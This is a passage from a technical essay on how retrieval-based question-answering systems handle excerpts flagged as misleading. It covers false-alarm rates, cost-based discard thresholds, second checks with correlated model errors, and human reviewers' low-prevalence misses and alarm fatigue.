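- **GPT-4o:** with one passage per question, filtering lowered accuracy on all five tests, by 0.2 to 4.0 points.

Lost evidence can't fully explain GPT-4o's decline. On the MedQA test, it scored 92.2% with no passages, 90.2% with one unfiltered passage and 88.6% with filtering. If the filter had only removed passages, the score should have moved back towards 92.2%. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

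The most damaging filter rejected 84% of the HotpotQA paragraphs that contained the answer, even at its most lenient threshold. Kumar (2026), an independent researcher working alone, tested this filter in *Verification Without Sufficiency*. It was an entailment model that scored each paragraph separately against the original question. For example, one question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One paragraph identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and another describes her government post. Neither is enough alone, so a filter that expects each to settle the question will tend to reject both.

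Kumar compared seven ways of selecting evidence on three datasets, with three sizes of answering model and two prompts. Filtering each paragraph separately gave the worst answers in every combination, worse even than not filtering. The drop in answer quality was larger for more capable models.

Testing paragraphs against the dataset's own sub-questions raised the area under the ROC curve for evidence needed at later steps from 0.546, close to guessing, to 0.840. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the sub-questions, the area was only 0.637. A context-expansion check should therefore test each excerpt against the partial answer for its own step, though it could still discard good evidence if the sub-questions are badly written.

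### Could discarding favour sources without caveats?

Careful authors often state the limits of their findings, and those statements probably cause false alarms. A system that discards every flagged excerpt might therefore gradually favour sources that mention no limits. No one seems to have tested this, but the earlier example of uneven error rates shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose the checker wrongly flags 15% of sound excerpts that are followed by a harmless caveat and 1% of other sound excerpts. If a system has one of each for the same sub-question, it has a 14.9% chance of losing only the excerpt with the caveat and a 0.85% chance of losing only the other one. When exactly one survives, it is the one without a caveat about 95% of the time.

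A question answered in five steps, with one excerpt per step, would have a 56% chance of losing at least one excerpt if all its sources had caveats, and a 4.9% chance if none did. Answers about clinical trials could lose far more evidence than answers about sports results, even if the excerpts were equally sound.

The check also can't detect a source that is itself one-sided. If a press release says that the drug lowers mortality and never mentions year two, adding more of its text won't change the verdict. The full trial report gives both results, so an excerpt from it can fail the check. The flag would be correct, but discarding the excerpt would leave only the press release as evidence, and the system would still answer "yes". The answering model might not correct the imbalance either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* cites Wan and colleagues (2024), who found that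 language models choose evidence more for its relevance than for its credibility.

The position of a caveat may matter as much as its presence. If the excerpt itself contains the caveat, as in a drug that "may lower mortality in some patients", the verifier sees it with or without the surrounding context, so adding context is less likely to change the verdict. If the caveat is in the next sentence, the verifier sees it only when context is added. The bias might therefore fall mainly on authors who state a finding plainly and then qualify it.

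The closest measurement comes from Abbasi and colleagues' detector of hijacked AI agents, which raised false alarms more than three times as often on hard negatives as on ordinary sessions. A developer could test for the same pattern in excerpts by comparing false-alarm rates on sound excerpts with and without a nearby caveat, matched by subject and type of source. The developer could then compare the final answers before and after discarding the flagged excerpts to see whether they had become more certain than the evidence allows.

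## What should happen to a flagged excerpt?

When a checker flags an excerpt, the system can usually attach the surrounding text and answer the sub-question again instead of discarding the excerpt. This keeps the evidence if the flag was a false alarm and gives the model a chance to fix its answer if the flag was correct. In the running example, checking the flags a second time raises precision from 14% to 74%, but only to about 23% if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms. A person would need about 48 hours to read all 575 flags, and people tend to miss errors when most of what they read is sound.

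### Five responses

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect of a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the excerpt | The step loses sound evidence | Removes the misleading evidence but puts nothing in its place |
| Lower its weight | Small if other excerpts support the answer | Small unless another excerpt contradicts it |
| Attach the surrounding text and answer again | More text to read, and occasionally a worse answer | The model can correct the answer |
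| Seek a second source | Another search, which may find nothing | The new source may expose the error, unless it has the same gap |
| Send it to a person | A few minutes of the reviewer's time | The person can correct the answer |

Lowering a flagged excerpt's weight makes sense when several excerpts address the same sub-question. If a system weights each excerpt by the probability that it is sound, then at a base rate of 1%, a flag with 14% precision lowers the weight from 0.99 to 0.86. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but a misleading excerpt also keeps most of its influence. The flag matters mainly as a tie-breaker when two excerpts disagree. If the step has only one excerpt, the system can do little more than mark the partial answer as provisional.

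A second source can supply information missing from the first document, which attaching more of that document can't do. But there may be no independent source if only one trial has studied the drug. If the system then drops the excerpt because nothing confirms it, a false alarm leads to the loss of a sound excerpt, just as it would under automatic discarding, and the search adds extra work.

### Why attaching context makes a false alarm cheap

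In the drug example, suppose the checker wrongly flags the excerpt that precedes the remark about patients over 70. The system gives the answering model both sentences and repeats the question. The model will probably still answer "yes" and may add that the effect was somewhat smaller in older patients, which improves the answer. If the next sentence is instead the one about year two, the model can replace "yes" with "only in the first year or so". If the system had discarded the excerpt, the model would have had no evidence in either case.

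The system adds little text if it attaches extra words only to flagged excerpts. Suppose the 10,000 excerpts come from 2,000 five-step questions, and each flag adds 500 words. The 575 flags add about 144 words per question, compared with 2,500 if the system attached the same amount to every excerpt. Each flag also requires another run of the answering model, and if the answer changes, the system has to redo the later steps that depend on it. Even if all 80 correct flags fell on the first step of a question, redoing the later steps would add 320 runs, bringing the total to 895 on top of the original 10,000.

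The answering model can also misread the caveat, as the checker did. Suppose the longer text corrects 90% of the answers based on misleading excerpts and spoils 10% of those based on sound ones. That means 72 answers corrected and about 50 spoiled. If a spoiled answer is as bad as a lost excerpt, attaching context is worthwhile whenever being misled is more than 0.7 times as bad as losing sound evidence. The threshold for discarding was 6.2 times. If the model spoiled half of the answers based on sound excerpts, the threshold for attaching context would rise to 3.4 times.

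These shares are invented because no one seems to have measured them for flagged excerpts. A developer could probably keep the second share low by attaching the text without telling the model that a checker objected to the excerpt. Verma's stricter prompt for legal citations made models reject more sound citations, and a warning could have a similar effect.

A simpler design would give the answering model the longer text from the start. A context-expansion check already has a verifier read that text for every excerpt that reaches the comparison, so most of the computation happens before any flag appears. The simpler design might take no more computation, and it would produce no false alarms. But every answer would depend on the model finding the relevant sentence in a longer passage, and the short excerpt could still mislead a person who saw nothing else. A developer should test this design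 before building a checker.

### When discarding is the better choice

Some checkers give each excerpt a probability p of being misleading. Let M be the cost of being misled and S the cost of losing a sound excerpt, as before. Keeping the excerpt costs pM on average, and discarding it costs (1 − p)S. Discarding is cheaper when:

p > S / (S + M)

This is the earlier break-even condition applied to one excerpt at a time. If being misled is 6.2 times as bad as losing sound evidence, the threshold is 14%, which is the precision of the flags in the running example. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general case of decisions in which different errors carry different penalties.

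| Cost of being misled, compared with losing sound evidence | Discard when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| One third | 75% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

For a question about film history, a system might discard an excerpt only if the excerpt is more likely than not to mislead. For a question about a drug dose, a few per cent chance could be enough to discard it, provided the system then declines to answer. If the system guesses from memory instead, the penalties given earlier make the threshold 1 − a, where a is the chance that the guess is right. GPT-4o-mini answered 29.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly from memory, so a system using it should discard an excerpt only if the chance that the excerpt is misleading exceeds about 71%.

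The rule needs a calibrated score, meaning that about 20% of the excerpts scored at 20% are misleading. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still can't guide decisions if it gives every case the same average probability. A checker would do this if 1% of excerpts were misleading and it scored every excerpt at 1%.

A score calibrated on one collection becomes wrong when the base rate changes. To correct it, the developer multiplies the score's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Suppose a checker calibrated on a benchmark where half the excerpts are misleading gives an excerpt a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 on the benchmark, but they are 1 to 99 when the base rate is 1%. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. At that base rate, an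 excerpt would need a benchmark score of 99% to have an even chance of being misleading.

This correction assumes prevalence shift, which *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines as a change in the share of each class while the items within each class look the same as before. If the new collection also has more harmless caveats, the developer needs new labels. According to the same paper, rescaling also leaves a label with a probability of zero at zero. If a checker assigns zero probability to the "misleading" label for a misleading excerpt, no new base rate will change its verdict.

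*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* also explains that a score only has to be accurate near the threshold if the base rate and the relative weight of misses and false alarms are fixed. If the base rate is uncertain, the checker has to be well calibrated over a wider range. With a threshold of 10%, the cutoff on the half-and-half benchmark's scale is 68% if the true base rate is 5%, and 96% if it is 0.5%, so the checker would have to be well calibrated between those two cutoffs.

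### Checking the flags again

A second check can remove many false alarms before anyone acts on them. Suppose it runs only on the 575 flags, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It keeps 72 of the 80 correct flags and, if its errors are independent of the first check's, about 25 of the 495 false ones. Precision is then 74%, since 72 of the remaining 97 flags are correct. But the second check also misses eight misleading excerpts that the first one caught, which lowers the detection rate from 80% to 72%.

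The second check's 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all sound excerpts, but the 495 sound excerpts that reach it are the ones the first check wrongly flagged. The table shows how precision depends on the share of those 495 that the second check also flags.

| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 74% |
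| 10% | 50 | 59% |
| 20% | 99 | 42% |
| 50% | 248 | 23% |
| 100% | 495 | 13% |

In the last row, precision is slightly lower than with the first check alone, because the second check removes only correct flags.

Published tests suggest that language models' errors often overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models with shared characteristics. Even two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

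High confidence doesn't identify the shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it across runs. The sample is small, and the paper describes this part as exploratory.

These studies used questions with several options, where two wrong answers can differ, but two checkers that both wrongly flag an excerpt always agree. The useful figure is therefore the share of the first checker's false alarms that the second repeats. A developer can measure this share by running the second checker on the labelled flags. The earlier sample of 200 contained 172 false alarms, enough to estimate it to within about 7 percentage points.

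Asking the same model again mainly removes random errors. Fox and colleagues found that repeated votes from the same judge didn't produce a usable detector of omissions in clinical notes. A second check should do better if it uses different evidence. The two-stage design for checking references does this by combining database lookups with a language model, though its low false-alarm rate is an upper bound.

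*One note in three* reports more encouraging results. One set of model passes searched clinical notes for errors, and a panel of models verified the findings. A physician reviewed 21 of the verified findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Because the physician reviewed so few findings, the 95% confidence interval for the share upheld runs from 77% to 99%. Errors were also far more common in those notes than in the running example.

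### When more evidence is worth its cost

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. Between them, a test is worth its cost and risk.

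The same approach works for excerpts, with keeping, discarding and checking again as the choices. If the second check costs k and the system discards whatever it flags, the average costs are:

- **Keep:** pM
- **Discard:** (1 − p)S
- **Check again:** k + p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fS

Here d and f are the second check's rates. Suppose being misled is six times as bad as losing sound evidence, and the effort of checking is a twentieth as bad as losing sound evidence. With d at 90% and f at 5%, checking again is the best option when p is between about 2% and 58%. Flagged excerpts, at 14%, are inside that range. Unchecked excerpts, at 1%, and excerpts that passed the first check, at 0.2%, are below it.

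If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the range of probabilities where checking a flagged excerpt again is the best option narrows to about 9% to 41%. At 14%, the expected loss from checking again is still about a third lower than from keeping or discarding the excerpt.

### What a quoted passage adds

A developer can require each flag to include the omitted passage that supposedly changes the answer. A program can then confirm that the passage appears in the source and lies outside the excerpt. This check removes flags based on invented text. In Verma's tests, for example, GPT-5 made false claims about what a cited page contained. Including the passage also saves the reviewer from searching the source for the problem.

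Finding the checker's quotation in the source doesn't prove that the flag is right. "The effect was somewhat smaller in patients over 70" is a genuine quotation from the source, but a checker could quote it in support of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in clinical answers between matching a source and supporting a claim.

The passage quoted in a flag is also an excerpt, so it too can mislead by leaving out context. If a flag quotes "the difference had vanished by year two" and the source continues "in the subgroup that stopped taking the drug", the original answer may still be sound. Reviewers should therefore see the quoted passage in context in the source, with the original excerpt and the claim beside it.

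The developer can also test the quoted passage automatically by giving the verifier only the excerpt and that passage. If the verifier still accepts the claim, the passage doesn't explain the changed verdict, which may have come from noise or extra length. Discarding every flag that fails this test would lose some correct ones, because a reversal can depend on several sentences in different places.

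### How much time review takes

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. The table shows the workload for the 10,000 excerpts.

| What people read | Items | Hours | Minutes per misleading excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All excerpts | 10,000 | 833 | 500 |
| All flags | 575 | 48 | 36 |
| Flags left by a second check that repeats half the false alarms | 320 | 27 | 22 |
| Flags left by an independent second check | 97 | 8 | 7 |

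The last column assumes that reviewers recognise every misleading excerpt they read. Even at 14% precision, the flags cut the time needed to find each misleading excerpt from more than eight hours to 36 minutes. If the quoted passages shortened each review to two minutes, all 575 reviews would take about 19 hours.

Some human review is hard to avoid when a flag has consequences for someone. According to Kim and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated reference checker in 2026, rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations and reported a significant false-positive rate. They describe a flag as an accusation against a named author and recommend treating it as a prompt for human review, not as a finding. Medical answers need the same caution, because an audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that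 at best 50.6% of a verifier's flags pointed to real hallucinations.

### People miss rare targets

Reviewers miss some errors, and they may miss more when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

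Later studies found the effect in professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, since the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study.

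Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners also miss rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, possibly because its task was easy.

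*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. Attention may also matter. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10% and 50% of the displays contained a target. The 10% condition is close to the case here, where 14% of flags are correct.

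Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 16% of the tools they were looking for when 10% of the pictures contained one. If reviewers of the 575 flags missed misleading excerpts at the same rate, they would dismiss about 13 of the 80 correct flags. They might miss a larger share if they read unflagged excerpts, of which only 0.2% are misleading. These are analogies, because judging whether a sentence changes an answer differs from spotting a tool in a picture.

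Reviewers could also err in the other direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time. When one category became rare and nobody told participants whether they were right, they began to include more doubtful cases in it. Reviewers who saw mostly false alarms and got no feedback might likewise start to accept weak flags.

Remedies have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier manipulations, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests inserting trials with known targets. A developer could similarly add 60 excerpts known to be misleading to the 575 flagged ones.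 This would take five more hours and raise the misleading share from 14% to 22%. The developer could also measure how many misleading excerpts the reviewers miss, a use that Evans and colleagues suggest for their own method of inserting known cases.

### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff who receive many false alarms may respond to alarms less often or more slowly. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff silencing or ignoring them. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* cites figures that 5% to 13% of monitor alarms lead to a clinical response and that answering alarms takes 35% of a nurse's working time. At 14% precision, the flags in the running example are only slightly more useful than those alarms.

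*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of the alerts they receive when ordering drugs and tests, often with good reason, though some overrides have led to serious harm. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself measure fatigue. One explanation the study considers is cognitive overload, which means people receive more information than they have time to process. If that is the cause, shorter flags with a quoted passage might help as much as fewer flags.

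*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes a rule of thumb that people respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they think is 90% reliable, and to about 10% if they think it is 10% reliable. Reviewers who treated excerpt flags this way would open about 80 of the 575 flagged excerpts. If they chose at random, they would see about 11 of the 80 misleading excerpts among those flagged, reducing the effective detection rate from 80% to 11%. The rule is second-hand and comes from bedside alarms, so these figures only illustrate how much could be lost.

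### High detection or high precision?

A developer could make the checker more sensitive and have people review the flags. Suppose this raises the detection rate from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The checker then raises 1,085 flags, of which 95 are correct, and precision falls from 14% to 9%. Reviewers need 90 hours instead of 48 and find up to 15 more misleading excerpts, which is nearly three extra hours of review for each one.

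For a hospital's guide to drug doses, three hours of a pharmacist's time may be worth spending to prevent one wrong answer. It may also be worth spending if the guide has only a few hundred excerpts and many people will rely on each answer for years. Kim and colleagues accept that ranking checkers by detection rate can make sense, depending on the base rate, how serious each of the two errors is relative to the other, and how much reviewers can read.

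The argument fails without the extra hours. With only 48 hours, reviewers could read 575 of the 1,085 flags. If they picked them at random, they would find about 50 misleading excerpts, compared with the 80 they would find using the less sensitive checker. Ranking the flags by a good score would reduce the loss, but reviewers would still have to notice the correct flags in a list where 91% are wrong. If the system discarded every flagged excerpt without review, the more sensitive setting would remove another 495 sound excerpts to catch 15 more misleading ones.
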